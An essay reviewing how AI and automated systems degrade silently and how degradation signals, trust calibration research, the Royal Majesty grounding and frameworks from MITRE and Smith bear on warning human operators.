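# Telling people when an AI system is getting worse: degradation signals in human-machine teams

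## Human-machine teams and what counts as degradation

A degradation signal is a notice to the people who work with an AI system that the system has begun to do its task worse than it normally does. A system's accuracy can change after purchase because it depends on the sensors and databases that feed the system, the software version, and the mix of cases. It can change when a hospital replaces its scanners, a drone flies into rain, or a company swaps one language model for another overnight. The answers still come in their usual form, so the people who act on them may not notice that more of them are wrong. Engineers, psychologists, and military and medical authorities have all worked on the problem, but without a common vocabulary.

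### Teams, tools and supervisors

In human-machine teaming, a person and a machine share a goal, both affect the situation, and coordinate their actions. This definition comes from *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021), a briefing that the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses prepared for the US Defense Department's test office. All three conditions must hold. A person and a machine that each search half of a disaster zone for survivors share a goal and both affect the situation, but they are not a team because they do not coordinate. The briefing's example of a team is a drone that finds a survivor in a collapsed building and alerts a ground robot, which pulls the survivor out and brings them to a human medic.

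The same briefing describes a tool as something that handles inputs and not goals, needs direct instruction, and completes only its assigned functions. A machine teammate may pick its own next task, or in effect hand one to the person. The glossary of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes supervisory control as an arrangement in which the operator sets the goals, watches whether operations are normal, and steps in when they are not. Unlike a supervisor, whose job is to watch, the medic has other work to do, and that work starts from whatever the drone and the robot deliver, which leaves less attention for checking them.

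*What, Why and When*, a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) on military uses, calls the notion of "team" problematic because it normally refers to people bound by solidarity. That seems fair as a point about the word, but the three conditions do not require solidarity. Software without a body is harder to place. The Atlantic Council's *Battlefield Applications for HMT* (2023) urged the Pentagon to extend its definitions to AI agents with no physical form, such as decision-support programs. Much of the evidence on degradation comes from such programs. Some of them, like a classifier that scores chest X-rays, are closer to the tool end of the range, but their users can still be misled when the output gets worse.

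### A measure, a baseline and a period

Degradation is a lasting or recurring fall in how well a system does its task, measured against a stated baseline, while the system still runs. To apply the definition, someone has to choose a measure of the task, a baseline and a period. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review of degradation in hospital systems, put it as a rule. A model has degraded when

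*m*(recent cases) < *m*(baseline cases) − *δ*

where *m* is the measure, for instance accuracy, the recent cases are those in a chosen window of time for which staff know the right answers, and *δ* is the fall that the hospital has decided in advance to tolerate.

Whether a system counts as degraded can depend on the measure used. Guan and colleagues describe a study that followed seven models for predicting acute kidney injury over nine years. The models could still rank patients by risk, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual rates of injury. This is degradation for a ward that treats every patient above a fixed probability, but not for one that uses the ranking to decide whom to see first. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a case among AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five successive windows while the diversity of the outputs fell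 by a factor of 6.5. That loss of diversity hardly matters for sorting invoices, but it matters a great deal if the system's task is to give a planner several different options.

Unlike a single error, degradation happens over a period. Suppose a system is right on 98% of cases and its errors are independent. It will make three or more errors in about one in thirteen batches of fifty cases, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. If its accuracy falls to 93%, about one batch in eight will still contain at most one error. An operator who judges by the last few dozen cases will therefore sometimes see a decline that isn't there and sometimes miss a real one.

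The baseline is the most awkward of the three. A user may never have seen the developer's test score, which comes from the developer's data. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, suggests that a hospital could record what its images look like when it accepts a model, and compare later images with that record. This gives a baseline for the inputs but not for the model's performance on them, and only a performance baseline can show that the model has got worse.

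### What degradation is not

Neither an outage nor uncertainty about one case counts as degradation. In an outage, the system stops running, and people usually find out soon enough. A low confidence score on a blurred image may reflect only the blur, not a decline in the system. The more important problem in practice is that a degraded system can assign high confidence to wrong answers.

A known limit is a condition, identified beforehand, in which the system does badly or should not be used. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), a handbook from the US non-profit MITRE, gives the example of an automatic landing system certified for crosswinds of up to 10 knots, which a pilot should not rely on in stronger wind. Another example is a system that has trouble picking out targets against blue-grey water. The handbook advises telling people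 about known limits when they first start using a system.

Drift is the term most often confused with degradation. It is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relation between its inputs and the right answers. Guan and colleagues distinguish three forms. The inputs may change, as when a model trained on elderly patients is used on younger ones. The frequency of the answers may change, as when an outbreak makes a rare disease common. The right answer for the same input may also change, as when a new guideline redefines a diagnosis. All three can cause degradation, and many authors use one word for both drift and degradation. Guan and colleagues give "model drift" as another name for degradation, the National Academies' glossary includes loss of accuracy in its definition of model drift, and *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* puts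 "drift" in brackets as a synonym for "degrade".

The data a model receives can change without a fall in its overall performance. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital system had taken before and after the arrival of COVID-19. A detector that used both images and model outputs picked up the pandemic, with some delay, but the overall score of the classifier, which looked for 14 conditions, stayed about the same.

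Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, show why this can happen. They write the accuracy lost in a shift as

loss = average over the old data of (*r* − 1) × *e*

where *e* is 1 for a case the model gets wrong and 0 for one it gets right, and *r* is the ratio of that case's frequency in the new data to its frequency in the old. (The formula assumes that the new data contain nothing that was impossible before.) Cases the model gets right contribute zero, so all that counts is whether its mistakes become more or less common. Suppose a camera system is always right by day and wrong half the time at dusk, and dusk makes up 10% of its images. Its accuracy is 95%. If dusk rises to 20% of the images, accuracy falls to 90%; if dusk disappears, accuracy rises to 100%. The inputs have changed by the same amount in both directions, and an alarm that measured only the size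 of the change would ring equally loudly for both.

Degradation can also occur without drift, when a faulty software update performs poorly on the same data the previous version handled well. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) accordingly defines a shift as harmful only when it causes an excessive loss of performance relative to nominal conditions.

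### Is rain degradation?

An example in the MITRE handbook is a good test of the definition. A targeting system is 98% accurate in dry weather but 93% accurate in rain, which makes targets harder for it to find. McDermott and colleagues use the example to illustrate a requirement that automation should show people how it has performed in specific contexts. They do not ask whether the system is degraded in rain or working at a known limit.

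Whether the drop in rain counts as degradation depends on what the operator was told. If the operator was given only the 98% figure, the system falls five points short of it whenever it rains, which is recurring degradation by the definition. If the operator was given both figures, 93% in the rain is normal, and 93% under a clear sky is a fault. If it rains a fifth of the time, a supplier could also truthfully quote an average of 97%, but the system would perform better than that on clear days and worse on rainy ones.

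A limit should count as known only if the operator knows about it and can tell when it applies. Otherwise, a supplier could print a long list of conditions in the manual and call every later failure a known limit. Someone who controls a drone from a dry room a thousand miles away may have read both figures and still expect 98%, because nothing on the screen shows the weather at the target. Without a report of rain, this operator can't use the two-part baseline. So for deciding what to tell operators, the baseline should be the performance they have been given reason to expect in conditions they can recognise. Engineers may keep another baseline for their own purposes, and the same performance can count as degradation against one baseline but not the other.

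### Three harder cases

Average accuracy can hold steady while accuracy falls for one kind of case. If that kind makes up 5% of the work, a fall from 95% to 75% within it lowers the overall figure by only one point. When Kore and colleagues raised the share of patients from one hospital site in their test data, the averaged scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual conditions moved more. The system has degraded for patients with those conditions, whatever the average, so the measure has to name the cases it covers. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) recommend routinely checking accuracy by sub-population. Poor accuracy for one group counts as degradation only if it used to be better. A participant in the interview study *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance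 in healthcare* describes a model that did very well on one group and then failed when tried on others. That model may never have worked for the other groups, in which case it had an undiscovered limit and had not degraded.

The system may also stay the same while the task gets harder. Rain can cause this, and so can a flu season that fills a clinic with ambiguous X-rays. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, points out that the questions may become harder over a long conversation with a language model, so a falling accuracy curve may reflect the questions and not the model. A researcher looking for the cause therefore has reason to hold difficulty fixed, as Şenol did. The distinction matters less to an operator, because more of the answers are wrong than the baseline led the operator to expect, and the definition counts this as degradation as long as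 the task is still the one the baseline described. It does affect the remedy, though. Going back to last month's software will not help if the cases have become harder, and taking over by hand may not either, since the person may find them just as hard.

An update can raise a system's average accuracy and still break cases the user had learned to trust. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes the user's knowledge as a map from inputs to "trust" or "don't trust", which people build up over many interactions. Suppose a system gets 900 cases in 1,000 right, and its user knows which kinds make up the other 100 and does those by hand. An update then corrects 70 of the 100 but introduces 40 new errors among the 900. Accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, but the team, which used to let no errors through, now lets through 40 because the user has no reason to check them.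 The user needs to be told that the system has degraded on the cases where they relied on it. Few large updates break nothing, so calling every update that breaks anything a degradation would be too strict. The tolerance *δ* has to absorb the trivial cases, but 40 unchecked errors in 1,000 would not be trivial in most jobs.

### Causes, and why they make so little noise

Causes fall roughly into five groups.

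- **Sensors.** *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* mentions new scanners, new imaging protocols and new ways of reconstructing images.
- **Data.** Besides drift, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, lists plain faults such as wrong formats, missing values and corrupted records.
- **Software changes.** Guan and colleagues describe catastrophic forgetting, in which a model updated on new patients loses what it had learned about earlier ones, rare diseases included.
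- **Load.** A service may answer late under heavy traffic, and a language model may lose its way in a very long conversation.
- **Deliberate restriction.** A provider may limit what a model does, or pass some requests to a weaker one.

A learned system often undergoes silent degradation, meaning that it gets worse without giving its users any sign, because its outputs look as they always did. A classifier returns one of its labels for any image, even one from a scanner not represented in its training data. The correct answers that would expose the errors often arrive late or never. Kore and colleagues note that confirming a diagnosis may take days, weeks or months. Automation can also remove the people who would have noticed the errors. If radiologists no longer read the X-rays that a program marks as normal, the usual audits of disagreement between readers also end. When people do stay involved,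 they may compensate for the machine's errors. Wojton and colleagues warn that a machine can perform below standard even while its team completes the mission, so the team's success is weak evidence that the machine is working well.

Language models add another difficulty, because fluent text looks competent. Şenol ran 100-turn conversations in which three older models had to track quantities such as a budget or a warehouse stock, with one exact right answer at every turn. With difficulty matched, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns. When Şenol replaced the transcript with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy stayed 0.52 to 0.59 higher. Measures of reasoning quality barely reflected the collapse. Logical coherence, which checks whether consecutive steps contradict each other, fell far less than accuracy. Stability, which checks how similar repeated answers are,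 went up, although only one of the models had complete data for it. Şenol's account of the mechanism fits both results, since a model that has the wrong number of crates can still reason consistently from that number and give the same wrong answer each time.

### Trust and reliance

The National Academies' glossary adopts Lee and See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. The two usually go together but need not. An overloaded controller may follow a recommendation she doubts because there is no time to work out another, and a pilot who trusts an instrument completely may cross-check it because the rules require it. Calibrated trust matches what the system can do in present conditions, so trust can become miscalibrated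 when the system degrades. An operator whose trust was right on a dry morning trusts the system too much once the rain starts, even though her trust hasn't changed. She can also trust it too little, if she goes on ignoring it after the sky has cleared because of what it missed in the rain. McDermott and colleagues say users need to understand when they can rely on the automation, when it needs more oversight, and when its performance is degraded or unacceptable.

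## Why a degrading system should say so

A degradation signal should keep people's trust calibrated when a system changes, and the argument for it has five premises:

1. People rely on a system roughly as much as they trust it.
2. Without a signal, their trust follows the reliability they experience, and follows it late.
3. The system, or a monitor attached to it, can detect the fall sooner than they can.
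4. A warning moves their reliance in the right direction.
5. They have something better to do than follow the degraded output.

If people's trust lags behind a system's performance and their reliance follows their trust, they will keep using a degraded system for too long. Warning them then prevents errors if a monitor can detect the decline early, they heed the warning, and they have an alternative. These five conditions are empirical and hold only in some jobs, so a designer has to check them for each system.

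### What a late discovery costs

Suppose an image-sorting aid falls from 95% accuracy to 70%, and its user is 80% accurate when she works alone. She was right to follow the aid before, but now she would do better without it. If she follows it for another 40 cases before she notices, she can expect 12 errors, 4 more than if she had worked alone. A warning after 5 cases would cut the expected extra errors to 0.5. But if the aid is still 95% accurate and a false warning leads her to work alone for 40 cases, she can expect 8 errors, 6 more than with the aid.

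A true warning therefore prevents 3.5 errors and a false one adds 6, so warnings reduce total errors only if more than about 63% of them are true. This threshold depends heavily on how long a false warning lasts. If an all-clear comes after 10 cases, a false warning adds only 1.5 errors, and the threshold falls to 30%.

The calculations assume that every error is equally bad and that the user either follows the aid on every case or ignores it. Real users can do something in between, such as checking only the cases that look doubtful. Each premise can still be applied to the example.

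### Reliance follows trust loosely

*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies of people taking advice from AI in risky or uncertain situations. When people reported less trust in the AI, their reliance on it did not consistently fall to match. The evidence is limited, since only one of the six studies deliberately exposed people to the AI's errors. In that experiment, trust ratings fell modestly and reliance fell by less. In another study, higher risk changed people's reported trust more than their behavior.

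USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, considers it an open question in aviation too whether people's stated trust in automation matches their use of it. To compare the two, it had 17 military aviators complete questionnaires and a multitasking simulation in which automation with 70% or 90% reliability was available for four subtasks.

A loose link between trust and reliance weakens the premise, but it does not obviously weaken the case for a signal. If people keep using an aid they have stopped trusting, a designer can't count on growing distrust to limit the damage. But a warning that only makes people warier may change little. Testing whether a warning works requires measuring what people do after it, and most of the studies that Fike and colleagues reviewed measured attitudes.

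### How late trust arrives

Two online experiments from 2024 tested how people's trust in an automated aid changes when its reliability changes. Participants saw a pattern of blue and orange squares for 1.2 seconds and chose the colour that covered more of it. The task was hard because the split was 51 to 49, and the aid gave its recommendation first. Over 300 trials in six blocks of 50, the aid's reliability changed by ten percentage points from one block to the next, falling from 100% to 50% for 45 people and rising from 50% to 100% for 53. Every ten trials, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they could trust the aid. The experimenters had told them that its accuracy might vary from place to place, but did not announce the changes or say whether the aid or the participant had been right.

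Where the aid got worse, trust fell, but with a delay. It rose slightly during the first block, when the aid was perfect, and then fell along a curve instead of in step with the aid. Where the aid improved from 50% reliability, trust declined steadily over the six blocks, although the aid made no errors in the last one. In the second experiment, 49 people used an aid that started at 70% reliability and reached 100% in the fourth block. Their trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off. After a bad enough start, 250 better trials can apparently fail to restore trust in an aid.

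In the group whose aid improved from 50%, accuracy rose as trust fell. This suggests that participants still relied on the aid's answers when they were unsure, though the experimenters did not measure reliance directly.

With no feedback, the participants could judge the aid only by their own glimpse of the pattern, which was a poor guide. In the first block, people with the 70% aid trusted it less than the other group trusted the 50% aid. People can also misjudge an aid's reliability when they quickly learn whether each answer was right. In *Human Behavioral Response to Fluctuating Automation Reliability*, participants classified ships with the help of automation whose reliability switched between high and low, and they saw the correct answer after every ship. Their estimates still did not match the true reliability at first, and a spell of low reliability reduced their later estimates.

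A simple learning rule describes many people's estimates in such experiments:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (*c* − old estimate)

Here *c* is 1 if the aid was right on the latest case and 0 if it was wrong, and *α* is the person's speed of learning. Cognitive scientists compared several models on the estimates of 240 people in ship-classification experiments. The best overall was a version with two learning speeds, in which a person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, and switches to the fast one when the two differ by enough. People differed a good deal, and for some the best model included no learning, especially when the aid's reliability dropped only from 90% to 70% and later recovered.

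Under the basic rule, a user who judges an aid only by its right and wrong answers must either notice degradation slowly or overreact to single errors. Suppose the aid's accuracy falls from 95% to 70%. A user starts with an estimate of 95% and will stop following the aid once her estimate drops below her own accuracy of 80%. Her average estimate crosses that line after 46 cases if *α* is 0.02, 18 if it is 0.05, and 3 if it is 0.3. But at 0.3 she would also abandon a healthy aid whenever it made a mistake, because one error would take her estimate from 95% to about 67%. A signal avoids this trade-off when it carries information that the answers don't contain, such as the fact that a sensor has failed.

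The closest recent test is on falls that come without notice. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, asked how large a fall has to be before people report it. Sixty participants looked for scratches on smartphone screens with an aid that was 75% or 90% reliable during training. It then lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points, and they pressed a "Failure" button if they judged that it had got worse. For the aid that began at 90%, the loss needed for a 50% chance of a report was about 16 points after 20 cases, 10 points after 40 and 5 points after 100. (The 16 is an extrapolation, since nobody faced a loss of more than 10 points.)

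By those figures, most people would notice the 25-point fall in the worked example within 20 cases instead of 40, and the delay would cause 2 errors instead of 4. But Tan and colleagues had asked their participants to verify every output and watch for a lasting decline. Someone who has other work to do, or who learns the right answers a week later, could easily need 40 cases or more to notice it.

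The participants also reported failures that had not happened. The fitted curves give a typical participant about a 9% chance of reporting a failure within 100 cases when the aid is still at 90%, and a 31% chance when it is still at 75%. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), a virtual-reality experiment, also found that people judged a robot's reliability before they had enough evidence. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 trials of a memory task with an automated aid, and the aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did.

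Trust can drop sharply after a visible failure, and it can also lag behind a decline that produces few visible errors. This complicates the premise that trust simply lags behind performance, but reassuring users who overreact to a failure that the aid is still reliable is about as important as warning users about a decline they have been slow to notice.

### Who can detect the fall first

A monitor can draw on more cases than an operator sees. If fifty clinics each send 20 images a day to the same model, the service that runs the model receives 1,000 a day, while each clinic sees only its own 20. A monitor can also detect changes that don't show in the answers, such as a dead sensor or a new software version, before the model gives its first wrong answer.

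Neither advantage guarantees an early and correct warning. When the right answers arrive late, the monitor has to rely on indirect signs. These can change without a fall in overall performance, as they did in the chest X-rays from the start of the pandemic. An early warning may therefore be uncertain, and the monitor's errors can overlap with those of the system it monitors.

A system can also stop working without anyone noticing. During the August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, the control-room alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, got stuck in an endless loop. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the report by the North American grid's reliability council, found that the company ran no periodic check on this software. Even if the support staff had done everything else right, they would not have known about the failure for at least 40 minutes. They knew that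 servers in the same system had failed but did not tell the operators.

An operator who sees no alarms can't tell whether the grid is fine or the alarm system has crashed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* listed among the causes that FirstEnergy had no procedures to keep its operators continually aware of the state of their monitoring tools. For part of that afternoon, information about the alarm failure was available at FirstEnergy, but the company had no reliable way of getting it to the operators.

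### Whether a warning moves people the right way

Most experiments on changing reliability include no warning, so they show the problem but not whether a warning would help. Tan and colleagues recommend showing operators trends, a history of performance and cues about the aid's current state, but they tested none of these. Fike and colleagues recommend confidence displays and explicit statements of uncertainty, and say that researchers still need to compare systematically how such designs affect reliance.

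*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) provides some evidence that a general warning reduces how much people adopt an AI system's bias. But people can't tell from a general warning when the system has begun to err more than usual, so they also need a notice when that happens. Participants in the 2024 colour experiments had heard that the aid's accuracy could fluctuate, and their trust still fell late.

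A warning can also make people rely on an aid too little. Suppose the aid in the example drops from 95% to 85% instead of to 70%, so it still beats the user's 80%. If a warning after 5 cases leads her to ignore the aid for the next 35, she can expect 1.75 more errors than if she had received no warning. She needs to know that the aid is less accurate than usual but still worth following, perhaps with a closer look at difficult images. A simple "degraded" light can't distinguish a drop to 85% from a drop to 70%, and experiments on displays are needed to determine how much detail people can use.

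### Something better to do

The example also assumes that the user does better alone than with the degraded aid. If she scored 60% alone instead of 80%, a true warning after 5 cases that made her drop the aid for the next 35 would add 3.5 errors, exactly as many as it prevented before. People who have worked with automation for a long time may well be less able to take over than they were when tested. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research in which passive monitoring reduced people's awareness of the situation and made them slower to take over after a failure.

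Even a capable person may lack the means to act on a warning. A nurse might learn that tonight's triage scores are unreliable but have no more control over the queue than before, because the scores decide its order and no doctor is free to reassess it. This seems to me the most serious of the objections, because better information does not by itself give anyone authority, time or another instrument to use.

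But the objection applies to warnings given without a fallback. It is a reason for the hospital to arrange a fallback before installing the alarm, and even with a poor fallback, the warning is still useful. The nurse can call for help earlier, postpone decisions that can wait, and write down which scores she doubts so that a colleague can recheck them in the morning. If she can do none of these things, the warning should go to someone who can.

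### Distrust and blame

Critics can also cite the trust experiments as evidence against warnings. If failures affect trust more than successes do, and an aid that starts badly never regains its users' trust, then a false warning might reduce trust in a sound system long after an engineer withdraws the warning. In the worked example, the false warning would lead to more than 6 errors, because the user would keep ignoring the aid after the fortieth case. We can only guess how far findings about an aid's errors apply to warnings about the aid, because none of the experiments gave people a warning and then withdrew it.

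Users can also lose trust in a system that stays silent about its degradation. A user who follows a 70% accurate aid through 40 cases will encounter about 12 errors, and if she discovers them, she learns that the aid is unreliable but not why or when. A warning that includes the cause lets her limit her distrust. If a targeting system does worse in rain, for example, its operator can distrust it in rain and rely on it again in clear weather. To do that, she needs to be told when performance recovers as well as when it drops, which is another reason to treat the all-clear as part of the signal.

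A supplier can point to an earlier warning to avoid blame after an accident, so it has a motive to issue many vague ones. "Performance may be reduced" is true of nearly every system on nearly every day, and an operator who stopped work each time the message appeared would get little done. Vicente and Matute note that the European Union's AI Act requires human supervision of AI in high-impact areas. Supervisors will struggle to catch errors, as the law expects them to, if their only warning is a sentence in a manual.

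The warning should be judged before the operator who received it, because it transfers responsibility to her fairly only if it reached her in time, identified what had changed, and left her something she could do about it. Operators tend to be blamed for missing faults that no one reported to them, so withholding warnings would not spare them. A time-stamped record of warnings can protect operators by showing when the monitor detected the fault and how long the message took to reach them.

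### The *Royal Majesty*

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board and a navigation system that could steer her along a programmed route. The system contained no machine learning, but it degraded silently. Its position estimate, normally accurate to within 100 metres, drifted until it was wrong by about 17 nautical miles, and the main display looked the same throughout. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs how this happened.

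Within about an hour of departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna separated at a connection. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without correcting for drift from wind and current. It signaled the change by chirping for one second, showing "SOL" and "DR" on its own small screen, marking its data as invalid in the stream sent to the autopilot, and closing an electrical switch meant for an external alarm.

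None of the receiver's warnings had any effect. The receiver was in the chart room, where an officer at the main console could not easily hear the chirp or see the letters, and nobody had connected an external alarm. STN Atlas, the company that made the autopilot, had not programmed it to check the invalid mark, because its designers expected a receiver without satellite data to send empty fields or a position that stopped changing. The autopilot therefore steered by the estimates as if they were satellite fixes.

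The officers had come to depend on a different alarm, which sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead reckoning differed by more than 200 metres. It had usually gone off during earlier, brief losses of signal. This time it could not, because both positions now came from the same speed and heading data and continued to agree as the ship moved away from them. The officers also plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the plot could not reveal the error.

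The crew had other ways of finding out. Loran-C, a radio navigation system with its own receiver on board, showed the ship's correct position at the grounding site, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The depth alarm could have sounded up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but the crew had left it at the harbour setting of zero metres.

On the second evening the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar about where and when he expected the one marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, well to the west. The second officer, who had the watch after him, never saw the next buoy, but he told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on course. Lookouts reported red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. At 22:25 on 10 June the ship ran onto a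 shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

A working alarm would have sounded on the first afternoon, in open sea, more than a day before the ship came near land. The officer on watch then was not the one who later ignored his own lookouts and might also have ignored an alarm. The NTSB concluded that an external alarm, or one that continued until somebody silenced it, would have alerted the officers shortly after they left Bermuda. It recommended continuous alarms, and bridge systems that compare independent position receivers and alert the crew when their positions differ.

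The NTSB's statement of probable cause nevertheless lists the watch officers' overreliance on the automation first, then the cruise line's failure to train them, deficiencies in the system's design and operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on what he saw. The cruise line released the second officer after the accident. STN Atlas had written in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. That was true, but nobody on the bridge could have learned from it that the antenna had come loose.

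## What human-machine teaming frameworks require

After the *Royal Majesty* ran aground, investigators recommended alarms and position checks that suit a ship's bridge. The designers of a drone or a hospital triage program need more general guidance. Researchers, many of them working for the US military, have tried to provide it in human-machine teaming frameworks, which set out how a machine should behave towards the people who work with it. Most of these researchers want the machine to show when it is getting worse, but few state how soon it should do so, how often it may be wrong, or how anyone would check.

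### MITRE's ten themes

MITRE's 2018 handbook has the most detailed list of requirements. It was prompted by the finding that the managers and engineers behind military systems were generally unfamiliar with research on how people work with automation. McDermott, Walker and colleagues reported this in *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance* (2017). They screened 76 papers, summarised 39 of them, and rewrote the advice as statements of what a system "shall" do, a form that engineers already use.

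The handbook sorts these requirements into ten themes. One covers the layout of information and another covers the design team's methods. The other eight cover the machine's behaviour: observability, predictability, directability, directing attention, exploring the solution space, adaptability, calibrated trust, and common ground, meaning that people and machine share an up-to-date picture of the situation and of each other's goals. Degradation has only a subheading, under adaptability, but requirements that bear on it appear under five themes. An operator would need them at different times.

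McDermott and colleagues want the operator to know, before anything goes wrong, where the automation is reliable, where it needs more oversight, and where its performance is unacceptable. Their evaluation form gives the example of a targeting system that notifies its user that it is 99% accurate over land but misses 22% of targets over water. This notice is less helpful than it looks because the two figures use different measures. If one image in 50 contains a target, a system that misses 22% of targets and never reports a false one is right on more than 99% of images, so the two figures could describe the same performance.

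Once performance starts to fall, the automation must alert the operator to abnormal behaviour, failures, malfunctions and changes in what it does. It must also tell the operator when its abilities do not match the task, including when the machine is unchanged but the work has become harder. These warnings must come early enough, and contain enough information, for the operator to intervene effectively. McDermott and colleagues add that feedback on current performance matters most when the operator and the machine are in different places, as with a drone pilot who can't see the weather at the target.

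The automation must also degrade gracefully, so that people have time to recover. A radio link that drops without warning fails this requirement. The operator must be able to understand what is going on, take over, and work manually.

Afterwards, the automation must explain its errors so that people do not abandon it. It must also give the context of past drops in performance, which could limit the lasting distrust that early failures can cause.

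McDermott and colleagues call their requirements evidence-based, and they cite research for nearly all of them. But they cite only two references in total for the six requirements under the subheading on degradation and failure, and a citation for a principle does not show that a system designed to follow it performs better.

### From a general requirement to a particular one

The handbook's requirements are deliberately general, and it acknowledges that some may contradict each other because no single system needs them all. Engineers are supposed to interview people who do the job, then choose among the requirements and adapt them. The handbook recommends 90-minute interviews with at least three to five people in each role. The first half hour covers the person's work and current equipment. The remaining hour covers questions such as which anomalies they worry about most, how they recognize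 subtle signs that things are going wrong, and in which conditions their system usually gives unreliable information.

The interviewers then sort the answers by theme. An engineer can proceed from there in two ways. One is to start from a general requirement and use the interviews to fill in the details. For an autonomous telescope, the requirement that operators can redirect the automation's tasks becomes two specific requirements: the operator can change the scan pattern, and can intervene if the telescope starts to close its dome.

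Alternatively, the engineer can start from what people said. After interviews about an Army planning tool, MITRE's researchers wrote that a planner wants to know whether position data comes from a military or a commercial source, to judge how likely an error is. Another interviewee wanted the tool to send a changed order only to the staff section it affected. No general requirement could have settled who should receive that signal.

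The same steps would work for a degradation requirement. Suppose several drone operators mention that their link fails in canyons. The requirement "The automation shall alert the operator to behavior that deviates from normal" could then become "The system shall alert the operator before the planned route enters terrain that is likely to block the link." The new version specifies the cause of the problem and when the alert must come, and a tester could check it.

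Interviews are best at uncovering failures that people have already experienced. The handbook's interviewees know an existing system, which may have no autonomy, but the requirements are for its successor. They can describe the canyon, but not how a classifier that hasn't been trained yet will behave when the enemy repaints its trucks.

To evaluate a finished system, McDermott and colleagues ask its users to rate each theme as high, medium or low, and to name what works and what needs improving. They tried this in 2017 on Advanced IMPACT, a prototype for commanding several unmanned vehicles. The evaluation found that a vehicle with a failed sensor carried on until the operator recognised the problem. The team suggested that software agents could step in and notify the operator. Still, user ratings are a weak test for silent degradation, because users who never noticed a failure may give the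 system a high mark.

### Observability, predictability and directability

Engineers sometimes treat three of the eight behavioural themes as a separate, compact model. McDermott, Walker and colleagues define observability as transparency about what the automation is doing relative to task progress. Predictability means people can discern and understand the automation's future intentions and activities. Directability means they can redirect its resources, activities and priorities, stop it, or take manual control.

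A machine needs to remain observable, predictable and directable as it degrades. When a delivery robot's battery begins to lose charge faster than usual, the robot is observable if the dispatcher can see the faster loss, predictable if she can see that it will stop before the last two deliveries, and directable if she can give those deliveries to another robot. If she can see the problem but can't reassign the deliveries, she is like the nurse who knows that the triage scores are unreliable but can't change the queue.

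Predictability is the hardest requirement to satisfy. The 2018 handbook requires automation to match the operator's expectations "under all circumstances", and a system that has got worse without the operator knowing no longer does. A signal can update those expectations to match how the system now behaves, though it cannot restore the system's earlier behaviour.

The problem MITRE set out to solve seems to have persisted. In *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics*, Morey, Walli and colleagues (2023) observe that forty years of research on how people and machines work together have produced plenty of design guidance but little large-scale impact. Like MITRE's researchers six years earlier, they put this down partly to poor translation into language that designers can use. They offer a "partial and preliminary" list of ten requirements for machines that take an active part in joint work,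 as a step towards heuristics, or rules of thumb, like those designers already use to judge whether software is easy to use. Designers are more likely to read a short list, but rules of thumb leave even more to their judgement than MITRE's requirements do.

### Smith's framework

Carol Smith, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, wrote her framework for teams that develop AI systems. *Designing Trustworthy AI* (Smith, 2019) bases it on existing codes of ethics and on good practice in software and interface design. *Implementing Responsible, Human-Centered AI* (Smith, 2022) groups it under four themes: accountable to humans, cognizant of speculative risks and benefits, respectful and secure, and honest and usable.

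In this framework, honesty is meant to help people calibrate their trust in the system. The team should be open about the system's boundaries, its limitations, and scenarios unfamiliar to it, and should "overcommunicate on issues". Smith also wants teams to monitor continuously for brittleness and data shifts. Carnegie Mellon University's *Letting Go of the Numbers* (2024), a keynote on measuring trustworthiness, also prioritizes continuous monitoring and oversight.

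The theme of speculative risks adds practical questions about who can report a problem and to whom, who is told if someone turns the system off, and what the consequences of turning it off are. MITRE's requirements focus on a machine and its operator, while these questions also cover people affected downstream. A hospital that switches off a degraded triage model protects its patients from bad scores, but it also sends more work to a ward that may not know why.

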